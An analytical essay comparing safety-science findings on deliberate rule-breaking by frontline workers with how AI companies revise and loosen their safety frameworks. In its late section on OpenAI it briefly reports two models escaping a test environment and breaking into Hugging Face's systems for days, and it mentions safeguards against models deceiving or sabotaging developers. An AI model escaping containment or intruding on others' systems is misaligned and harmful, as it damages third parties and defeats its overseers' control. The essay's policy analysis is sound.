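# Frontline rule violation and corporate loosening of AI safety commitments: where the comparison holds and where it fails

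## Rule violation at work and the loosening of AI safety commitments

People who do dangerous work, such as pilots, nurses, railway workers and chemical plant operators, often depart from written procedures on purpose. Researchers in safety science, which studies how accidents happen in such work, have examined this habit for decades and often conclude that the procedure was at fault, not the person.

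Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will detect and handle catastrophic risk from their own models. Some have since loosened their frameworks by making a commitment narrower, weaker or more discretionary, or by removing it. Their reasons can sound like those of railway workers who break rules, who say that nobody could have kept the rule or that keeping it got in the way of good work. Whether the findings about workers also apply to executives depends on exactly what researchers learned about workers and what the companies promised.

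### Errors and violations

The British psychologist James Reason became interested in rule-breaking because of Chernobyl. His chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, in *The Human Contribution* (2008), describes how the reactor disaster of April 1986 involved mistakes, including an operator's slip that let the power fall too far. In the last half hour, the operators also deliberately broke safety procedures several times, though they did not intend to destroy the reactor. They were trying to finish testing a voltage generator, which was itself a safety device.

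An error is unintended, whereas a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. In *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA), gives everyday examples of errors: someone moves a switch up when it should go down, forgets to indicate at a junction, or misjudges overtaking in an unfamiliar, under-powered car. The HSA prefers the milder term "non-compliance" to "violation", and says most of it comes from a desire to get the task done.

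Slips and deliberate violations need different remedies. A better-designed switch or a checklist will catch slips, but it does little about a worker who knows the rule and has decided to break it. For that worker, the HSA recommends explaining the reasons for the rule, supervising more closely, and removing whatever makes people cut corners, including unnecessary rules and unrealistic workloads.

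Reason sorts violations by what drives them. A routine violation is one that has become a group's normal way of working. In a city park, for example, people going from the bus stop to the underground station wear muddy tracks across the grass instead of following the paths the landscape architect laid out. Routine violations are common where the official procedure is clumsy and people are rarely punished for breaking it or rewarded for following it.

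An optimising violation serves a private goal unrelated to the task. A driver who speeds for pleasure still wants to get from A to B, but speeding does not help the driver get there safely. Reason also mentions bored ship's officers who pass too close to another vessel to show off their ship-handling, a habit that contributed to several collisions.

Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, are those that circumstances push workers into. A mild example is a labourer who leaves off protective equipment because it is uncomfortable in a particular spot. In Reason's own, harsher example, British Rail forbade its shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons stopped. But the coupling shackle was sometimes too short to fasten except at the moment when the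 wagons met and compressed the buffers, so the shunter had to stand between them to do the job. In British Rail's last years, the buffers trapped and killed a number of shunters every year.

The shunters' rule was unworkable, meaning that people could not follow it and still get the job done. In Reason's account, such rules can arise without stupidity on anyone's part. After each accident, managers prohibit whatever went wrong that time. Each amendment shrinks the range of permitted actions, while the range of actions the job requires stays about the same. Eventually the rules prohibit something the job requires.

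Exceptional violations happen in rare emergencies. For example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other was trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in anyway and collapses too. Airline captain "Sully" Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson River is an example with a better outcome.

In Reason's view, whether it is right to break a rule or follow it depends on how good the rule is in the situation at hand. After the first explosion on the oil platform Piper Alpha in July 1988, for example, the emergency procedure sent everyone to the galley area near the top of the platform, directly in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. Some divers disobeyed, climbed down, and reached a rescue boat. Reason calls what they did a "correct violation". That label is easy to apply afterwards. Reason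 similarly admits that the outcome of the battle usually settles whether generals were right to disregard orders or the rules of war.

### The sharp end and the blunt end

Most of the people in these examples work close to a hazard that can kill them. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods (1994) borrow two terms from Reason. People at the sharp end, such as pilots, surgeons, nurses and power plant operators, deal directly with the hazard. People at the blunt end set the rules, resources and goals under which the others work. For a hospital, the blunt end includes administrators, nursing managers, government regulators and insurers. Cook and Woods argue that people at the blunt end create many of the dilemmas that people at the sharp end must resolve, often in a hurry.

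The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized. According to Reason, only two officers were available to supervise three widely separated operations. The master assumed the doors were shut because nobody had reported otherwise. He could not check from the bridge because management had refused to pay for warning lights, which the company later fitted to other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. An investigator who looked only at the crew would have found a breach of shipping regulations but missed the conditions that contributed to it.

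Reason (2000), in *Human error*, distinguishes two approaches to safety management. Under the person approach, managers trace an unsafe act to failings such as forgetfulness or inattention in the frontline worker. Under the system approach, they ask what conditions set that worker up to fail. Safety scientists mostly favour the system approach, and much of their reluctance to blame workers comes from it. That reluctance concerns frontline workers, and the same analysis that excuses the ferry's crew supports criticism of the managers who refused the lights.

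### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Other companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

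The early frameworks centred on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place or work stops. Anthropic (2026) describes its first policy this way in retrospect. Under its threshold for weapons of mass destruction, if a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a package of protections called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied the package in May 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) states the general promise behind it, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

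OpenAI's version has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in one of the areas the company tracks needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it, even if no one plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that stronger safeguards were now necessary.

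Not every framework has this much structure. By METR's count, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and reported that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. By its scoring, a developer that copied the best current practice on every point would get 54%, three times the median. This vagueness weakens the comparison with railways a little, because British Rail's rule about standing between wagons was clear enough that everyone knew when a shunter was breaking it.

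Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version and the fifth of that year. OpenAI's current framework is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still classifying models under it in September 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 when METR made its list in December 2025.

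Meanwhile, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also handles legal duties largely in separate documents and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

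Revising a safety framework does not always loosen it. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its framework by giving the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside review of its risk reports. OpenAI's next revision could be looser or tighter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said in August that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, which is just what a worker says about an outdated procedure. Yet in the same announcement OpenAI made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. A looser text also does not always mean looser conduct. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new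 advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Still, some revisions are plainly loosenings, and a very small early one shows why people compare them to rule violation in frontline work. Anthropic's first policy required a round of model tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra days had made the tests better, and it extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. In one notice, Anthropic had admitted missing a rule, complained plausibly that the rule was harming the work, and rewritten it. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic went much further and dropped its promise to hold its risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do.

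### Two ways to read a loosened commitment

What should an outsider make of such a revision? Safety science seems to offer two answers, and they pull in opposite directions. The lenient reading goes like this:

1. Competent people break a rule when they cannot follow it and still do the job.
2. When that happens the rule is usually at fault, and someone should rewrite it.
3. Executives who loosen a safety commitment are in a relevantly similar position.
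4. So a loosened commitment calls for redesign rather than blame.

The warning reading starts from the same kind of workplace and ends somewhere else:

1. People who work near a hazard come to accept, step by step, what they once treated as a warning sign, because each departure that ends well makes the next one look safe.
2. Accidents often come at the end of such a series, when one more tolerated departure coincides with other failures.
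3. A company that loosens its commitments revision by revision, with no disaster in between, is in a relevantly similar position.
4. So each loosening is a step towards an accident, and outsiders should treat it as an alarm.

Both arguments are reconstructions. They assemble things that people say separately, and nobody quoted here has defended either one in full.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, responded to Anthropic's version 3.0 with a view close to the lenient reading. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. One can accept this point about candour without believing that the old commitment was a bad rule. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

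The first premise of the warning reading draws on what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance. Reason comes close to the second premise when he suggests that the crews at Chernobyl and Zeebrugge had probably broken rules before and got away with it, and that disaster came only when their latest violations combined with other failures that no single person could have foreseen.

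The best-known public remark in this spirit came from Chris Painter, a director at METR, who spoke to TIME in February 2026 about version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Painter liked the new emphasis on transparent risk reports and public safety roadmaps but feared that the more flexible policy could produce a "frog-boiling" effect. The phrase refers to the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water warms so slowly. Painter's concern that flexibility in this one policy might allow a gradual slide is weaker than the claim that every loosening brings an accident closer.

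Both readings can fit a single act. Reason observes that a shunter who first stands between the wagons because there is no other way may keep doing so even when there is another way, because it proved easier. The unworkable rule explains the first violation but may explain little about the hundredth, and a manager who sees only the hundredth cannot easily tell whether the rule or convenience is the reason for it.

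Both arguments also need their third premise, which carries them from people in dangerous jobs to companies. Four differences between the shunter and the executive put that premise in doubt, particularly for the lenient reading. First, the shunter breaks a rule that somebody else wrote, while the executive rewrites the company's own. Second, a shunter who breaks a rule saves some effort and risks being crushed, whereas a company that loosens a commitment may gain an advantage over its competitors and leave much of the risk to other people. Third, a supervisor can watch the shunter work, but outsiders know about a developer's safety work mostly from what the developer chooses to publish. Fourth, British Rail could count its dead each year and change the rule book, but a catastrophe of the kind these frameworks address might leave no one able to do the same.

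## What studies of operators found

The lenient reading rests on two claims about operators, the people who do hazardous work under procedures that others wrote. The first is that competent operators break a rule when they cannot follow it and still do the job. The second is that the rule is then usually at fault. Studies on oil platforms, in hospitals, on ships and in an air force squadron support the first claim fairly well. They support the second less well, because many violations in the same workplaces were simply quicker than following the rule.

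### Breaking rules to get the work done

In the 1990s, psychologists from Leiden and Manchester studied rule-breaking among offshore oil and gas staff in the North Sea. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending The Rules*, a conference paper from 1998 with a co-author at Shell, describe a survey of 182 operators and supervisors. They wanted to know what separates people who often break rules from people who seldom do. Four factors did most of the predicting:

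1. People expected that they would have to bend the rules to get the work done.
2. They felt able and experienced enough to do the job without following procedures slavishly, a feeling that the paper calls "powerfulness".
3. They saw opportunities for short cuts, or for doing the job better.
4. Poor planning left them solving problems as they arose.

Together these four factors accounted for 62% of the variance between people in how much they broke rules. Hudson and colleagues also tested the theory that people are lazy and will break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. It accounted for only 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to 67%. Good intentions also predicted little; most of these people meant to follow the rules, and many broke them anyway.

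Hudson and colleagues explain the result about punishment by saying that Shell companies had already largely solved the problems of supervision and intention, so more effort there would achieve little. If supervisors watch nearly everyone closely, supervision cannot explain why one person breaks more rules than another, even if it is the reason that nobody breaks very many. The survey therefore gives no grounds for thinking that supervision and punishment would be useless in a workplace that had neither.

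An earlier offshore study sorted staff by attitude. "Sheep" disliked breaking rules even when circumstances forced them to, whereas "wolves" did not mind. Wolves made up 63% of those who responded. The percentages that Hudson and colleagues give imply that about 47% of the wolves and 39% of the sheep had recently broken rules. That gap is smaller than the labels suggest, so something about the work was pushing even reluctant people to break rules.

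Many American hospitals have nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine so that a computer can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used such systems at five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed 31 nurses, made 62 structured observations, interviewed 29 nurses, sat in on staff meetings and reviewed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals.

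The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Among the causes, patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and some computer carts did not fit through the doors of patients' rooms. Some medicines would not scan because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. A pharmacy might also send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40-milligram tablet.

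Nurses worked around barcode scanning by fixing spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or by wearing several on a sleeve. The computer accepts a scanned copy, but the scan no longer checks who is in the bed. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 logged doses. Catchpole writes in *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems* that managers often take such departures from procedure for poor practice or even negligence. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds and traced many to the design of the system.

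Recent field studies have had similar results. *Workplace fiddles in the shipping industry* (2020) draws on interviews with 37 seafarers on four ships, who bent rules to stay safe while remaining profitable to the people who controlled their labour. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Royal Netherlands Air Force flight squadron for *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022). In 30 of the 33 goal conflicts they collected, complying with the rules got in the way of productivity.

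In 22 of the 33 situations, squadron members had invented a routine. For instance, requesting land to train on took at least two weeks and a lot of paperwork, so someone condensed the necessary information onto one A4 page. That routine was within the rules, but 12 of the 22 were not. Those 12 ranged from missing a self-imposed learning goal to violating a flight rule.

The ten routines that broke no rule complicate the first claim slightly. When people cannot do a job well under the rules as usually applied, they sometimes find another way to do it that still complies. A violation therefore shows that someone found the rule an obstacle, but not that they had no compliant alternative.

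### Whether the rule is at fault

Hudson and colleagues report that offshore staff's opinions of their procedures were a poor predictor of problems. They suggest several reasons: North Sea procedures were generally good, people who break a rule every day stop noticing, and others judge a procedure by when they last broke it, whatever its quality. If bad rules caused most violations, staff with a low opinion of their procedures should have had the most trouble with them, so the survey gives that claim little support. Bad rules may still have caused violations that the survey could not trace to them, because opinions about a rule don't measure its quality.

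A finding about workers who obeyed offers better support. According to Hudson and colleagues, studies of the American nuclear industry traced most procedure problems to workers who followed incorrect procedures. A typical instruction for testing a valve read "Open and close the valve". The writer wanted a quick check that would end with the valve open, as it had been before. Workers followed the instruction literally and left the valve closed. In this case the procedure was at fault, and a more independent-minded worker would have done better.

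The hospital evidence is harder to sort. For about 24,600 of the roughly 31,800 medication overrides that Koppel and colleagues could classify, nurses had reported only that the item would not scan, which could mean a smudged label, a dead scanner or a nurse in a hurry. Koppel and colleagues say the spare barcodes on doorjambs and sleeves saved time and effort, and link most workarounds to attempts to save time.

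Scanning was also useful. Over one later year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every thousand scans, apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient instead of overriding the system. Hardly anyone would take the workarounds as a reason for nurses to stop checking whom they are about to medicate. The redesign was needed mostly in the equipment and the work around the rule: batteries, carts, wristbands, and the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked. So where the lenient reading is right that a violation calls for redesign rather than blame, the redesign may keep the requirement and make it easier to meet.

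Koppel and colleagues report that such changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds. But Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a newer observational study that found barcode problems still rampant. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, listed barcode workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

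Studies of other trades also recognize that some workers break rules for convenience. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* (2018), a study of construction crews, distinguishes habitual corner-cutting, done to finish on time or save effort, from situational violations. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* reports on observations of and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists. Their violations depended on the nature of the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetists themselves, as individuals and as members of a profession.

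The operator on the spot is also not always the better judge of danger. For *Catching them at it* (2007), Iszatt-White spent time with road maintenance crews and examined how they saw the risks their safety rules addressed. Some of these risks had outcomes that people knew about but underestimated because the harm came late. An experienced crew may know well which shortcuts lead to a crushed foot the same day and still misjudge a danger whose harm takes much longer to appear.

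The second claim is therefore too strong, because these studies don't support "usually." Many violations show that something about the work needs fixing, and sometimes that thing is the rule. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a research review, concludes that no single response suits every kind of rule-breaking, and that managers may need anything from punishment to compassion depending on why the rule was broken.

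### How violations spread and settle

Surveys and observations mostly capture a workplace at one time. To explain how practice changes over the years, safety scientists often turn to a model that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1997. Imagine all the ways of doing a job as points in a space with three boundaries. Past one boundary the business fails because the work costs too much. Past another, the staff cannot bear the workload. Past the third, accidents happen. The model then runs as follows:

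1. Rules and plans never settle every detail, so people try small variations in how they work, day after day.
2. Managers press for lower costs, which pushes work away from economic failure.
3. Workers look for ways to spend less effort, which pushes it away from unbearable workload.
4. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary of safe operation.
5. A well-protected system has several layers of defence, so a breach of one usually has no visible effect. People get no warning that they have moved.
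6. Eventually an ordinary variation by one person coincides with what others have done, and an accident follows.

Rasmussen used the Zeebrugge ferry disaster as an example: people in different parts of the operation had each made choices that saved money or time locally, and none of them could see how those choices fitted together. Bryden (2005), in a presentation for Shell, suggests that people often can't see this because violators assume everyone else is following the rules and, since violations are against the rules, tell nobody about their own. Hudson and colleagues give the example of a driver speeding in the desert, which seems harmless until the car meets a ridge of loose material and the driver turns the wheel the wrong way.

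In Rasmussen's model, even a good, workable rule will erode if following it takes time and breaking it does no visible harm. The model therefore supports the warning reading, on which each tolerated departure is a step towards an accident, more than the lenient one.

René Amalberti and colleagues adapted the model to health care in 2006 and reached a less alarming conclusion. In their account, designers and managers first use rules and other defences to define a safe way of working. Staff then move somewhat outside it because they are under pressure for output and find the job more satisfying that way. Practice often settles there, with staff breaking rules in ways that colleagues and superiors tolerate or even encourage. Most of these violations have limited consequences for safety. Some people later commit extreme violations that can do real harm, but practice can also stay where it is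 or move back.

Amalberti and colleagues argue that frequent violations can be a sign of a very safe system, because a system with many defences has many constraints to violate. In the safest industries, violations may outnumber errors. The researchers think nobody can eliminate violations, so they recommend managing them by relaxing some constraints, having colleagues monitor each other more closely, and restraining the few individuals who are dangerous.

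Rasmussen's and Amalberti's accounts differ on what to expect after a violation is tolerated. In Rasmussen's, the pressures continue to act unless something counters them, whereas in Amalberti's, a group can break the rules for years without getting any worse. Both accounts only sketch a mechanism, and neither can be used to work out how much margin is left. A supervisor who sees a stable habit of rule-breaking therefore cannot tell from the habit alone whether it will stay stable or get worse.

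*When good workers ignore the rules*, a report published by the government of Alberta, found that the workers studied often broke rules deliberately. It describes how routine rule-breaking comes to seem normal when workers do not correct one another.

### Two models of rules

The disagreement over violations stems from a disagreement about what rules are for. In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys reviewed the literature since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two views of rules. In model 1, rules are limits that experts and managers impose on operators from above. In model 2, rules are know-how that operators develop and adapt as they work. Hale and Borys see strengths in both models, which Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe in detail.

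| | Model 1: limits from above | Model 2: know-how from users |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows best | Experts and managers | Experienced operators |
| When rules change | Rarely, mostly after an accident or a big change in the work | Continuously, as people learn |
| What a violation is | A wrong act that managers should suppress | Often a necessary adaptation |
| Strengths | Regulators can check written rules; consequences are clear; novices can follow them | Rules fit real conditions; operators can handle exceptions; the group's experience counts |
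| Weaknesses | Treats operators as robots; rule books grow with every exception; paper and practice diverge | Outsiders cannot easily inspect unwritten rules; novices struggle to learn them; expert adaptation looks much like carelessness |

Model 2 sounds more humane and fits the shunters and the nurses, but its weaknesses matter a lot to anyone outside the group. A regulator, a new recruit or a member of the public cannot check an unwritten rule known only to the people who follow it.

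In a companion paper, Hale and Borys (2013) try to combine the two. They propose that organisations keep written rules but constantly monitor and adapt them. The people who must follow the rules would help write them and talk regularly with their immediate supervisors about how the rules work in practice.

In the Dutch squadron, where that conversation did not happen, the parent organisation followed model 1 while squadron members quietly followed model 2. People outside the unit could not see seven of the twelve rule-breaking routines. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues judged that four of the 22 routines made the work safer and that four others made it slightly riskier. They found evidence in only one case that anyone had tested for new risks, and none of the routines had been added to the official rules. As a result, the routines did not get the scrutiny that written rules allow, and other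 units had no way to learn from them.

Not everyone in the field welcomes the turn towards the operator's point of view. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticises newer approaches, such as Safety-II, Safety Differently and resilience engineering, that have urged safety practitioners to rethink their work. Anyone who borrows the lenient reading from safety science is therefore borrowing from a field where researchers still disagree about related approaches.

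### Weak points in the evidence

Much of this research relies on self-reports, and workers explaining their own rule-breaking have a reason to say "I had to" rather than "I couldn't be bothered". The offshore survey has a further problem because the same people answered the questions about the four factors and about violations. Someone willing to admit that they expect to bend rules is probably also willing to admit that they have bent them, which would inflate the 60%.

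Newer work has the same problem. *A mixed-methods strategy to analyse the dynamics of safety violations* (2025), a study of construction workers in Hong Kong, builds its model around workers' stated intentions, such as being prepared to take short cuts. Hudson and colleagues had advised against this because they thought nearly everyone intends to behave. They recommended asking people what they expect they will have to do instead.

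Observation is better, but it can still miss workarounds. The nurses Koppel and colleagues watched knew they were being observed, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual. Some workarounds may also have become accepted as best practice, in which case the researchers would not have counted them.

The larger gap is in data on accidents. *The Predictors of Unsafe Behaviors among Nuclear Power Plant Workers* (2023) explains that researchers seldom use accidents as a measure because they are rare and collecting enough data takes a lot of time and money. Researchers count unsafe acts instead. Koppel and colleagues say they did not study harm to patients. In the squadron study, the researchers rated the risk themselves, based on stories they heard in interviews.

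The most direct evidence in this material linking violations to accidents is a survey of 1,656 drivers cited by Hudson and colleagues. Self-reported violations predicted involvement in accidents even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and time on the road, but self-reported errors and lapses did not. This counts against the lenient reading, that people break rules because they can't otherwise do the job, since few drivers need to speed to reach their destination.

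Accident investigations have implicated rule violations, but investigators commonly look early on for a broken rule, as *Management of safety rules* (2003) observes, and finding one gives them a ready case for assigning responsibility. Hudson and colleagues count five deliberate departures from written rules among the seven human actions that led directly to the Chernobyl disaster. After investigators had implicated violations, British Rail commissioned research on its shunters, which became Free's thesis *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (1994).

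When violations are routine, investigators will find them whether or not they did any harm. At the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the scanner for one dose in ten. Even if overrides were harmless, about a tenth of medication accidents there would still include an override. To show that violations cause accidents, investigators also need to know how often people commit them when nothing goes wrong, and accident reports rarely include that.

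The choice of workplaces may also skew the findings. Fisher and Chung (2025), in *The eyes and ears of the railway*, note that much research has focused on failures of safety culture rather than on the less visible practices that sustain good records. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues picked their squadron because it seemed good at inventing solutions. The offshore research was done for Shell and became the basis of a practical manual, *Bending the rules II*. This is a reason not to generalize the percentages to all workers, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

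### Conditions behind the findings

These studies say very little about senior managers. Hudson and colleagues do speculate that probably all managers are wolves, and that managers and supervisors are the people most likely to have the feeling of powerfulness that goes with rule-breaking. They offer no separate data on executives. What the researchers did learn, they learned from people whose work met most or all of five conditions:

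1. **Somebody else wrote the rules.** Nurses did not design the barcode system, and shunters did not write British Rail's rule book. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, carry findings about workplace rules up to whole companies, but their subject is companies under regulations that an outside authority imposes. They report that companies tend to regard such rules as "not invented here" and to obey the letter at best.

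2. **Operators repeated the same tasks many times.** The four hospitals with logs recorded about 308,000 doses in a single month. With that much repetition, people can learn which steps give trouble, and a short cut has time to become a habit.

3. **Operators had local knowledge that the rule-makers lacked.** A nurse knows that the cart will not go through the door. Hale and colleagues argue that the more closely a rule specifies an action, the more exceptions it will meet, and the people doing the work usually meet them first.

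4. **Operators had little power over deadlines, staffing or equipment.** A nurse could not order smaller carts or hire another nurse for the shift. Bending the rule was often the only adjustment within reach.

5. **The deviation was informal.** Practice changed while the written rule stayed in force. However well a group hid its habits, anyone who discovered them could still hold them up against the rule and see the difference.

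## Breaking a rule and rewriting one's own

A shunter who found British Rail's rule unworkable could break it or leave the wagons uncoupled, but he could not amend the rule book. The executives of an AI company can amend theirs. When a commitment gets in the way, a company has three options:

1. **Breach.** The company acts against a commitment that is still in force.
2. **Reinterpretation.** The company leaves the text alone and reads it so that it does not apply to the case at hand.
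3. **Revision.** The company changes the text through its own authorised procedure and then complies with the new version.

Operators mostly breach rules and sometimes reinterpret them, but they can seldom revise them. For example, a nurse who scans a spare barcode from her sleeve has, on a very literal reading, scanned the patient's barcode. Executives can do all three, and revision is the safest for them because it leaves no broken rule. Researchers who study hospitals and oil platforms count breaches, but the same count at an AI company could be near zero even if the company reduced its commitments every year.

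Revision also complicates the lenient reading, on which a broken rule calls for redesign rather than blame. A company that openly revises its framework is already redesigning, much as Hale and Borys recommend that organisations keep adapting their rules with the help of the people who follow them. On a railway, however, the shunter complains about the rule and a manager decides whether to relax it, and the manager can at least check whether the new rule would still keep shunters alive. An AI company that complains about its own safety framework makes that decision itself.

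### Three companies and their replies

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. A model card is the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it was tested for safety. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that the card took weeks to appear and contained little detail. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models, and it made further transparency promises at the Seoul summit. Google said the March release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. When sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of violating its Seoul commitments, the company said it was keeping them.

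Whether this was the clear breach it appears to be depends on what counts as a release. Google's distinction makes sense for managing a product but less sense for managing risk, since within days anyone with a free account could use the experimental model.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex centers on one cell of a table. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before models at that level are used at large scale inside the company. These safeguards protect against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

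OpenAI replied that the requirement covers only models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, that it had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was ambiguous and that future versions would make the intended meaning more explicit.

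OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework does mention long-range autonomy in the neighbouring column of the table, which describes the risk that a model that is good at hacking and can also act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's other safeguards. Protection against that risk is less useful for a model that cannot act alone for long. The doubt also existed before 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 framework, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability and adds the word "probably".

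Still, the column that lists the requirements contains no such condition. Elsewhere the framework requires a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry adds very little. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about what the text says, though OpenAI has a fair argument about its purpose.

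Much then depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, and that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report. If the critics read the requirement correctly, OpenAI was probably in breach, judging by its own description.

OpenAI's defence weakened within months. In July 2026 two of its models, one unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

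Several experts also told Nolan that the hack seemed to meet the Critical threshold, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that another model, Astra, might be at Critical. The company had done at least part of what the commitment required, having paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

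In April 2025 OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. But the rewrite covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) was still unfinished when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so failing to meet it was not a breach.

Anthropic had worded a similar statement as a commitment. In its first policy, of September 2023, it described its safety levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Lovely reported that it had still not defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The levels now referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards,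 and Anthropic no longer had to define the next one in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has written that it tested Claude Opus 4 against two such thresholds before releasing it.

Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not include in detail. One reader of the article questioned whether Anthropic had ever "reached" ASL-3, since it had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them.

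Different people can therefore describe this episode as a breach, a revision or a reinterpretation. Anthropic did not miss the deadline, because it dropped the promise about seven months before its due date. It is harder to say whether Anthropic was entitled to drop the promise.

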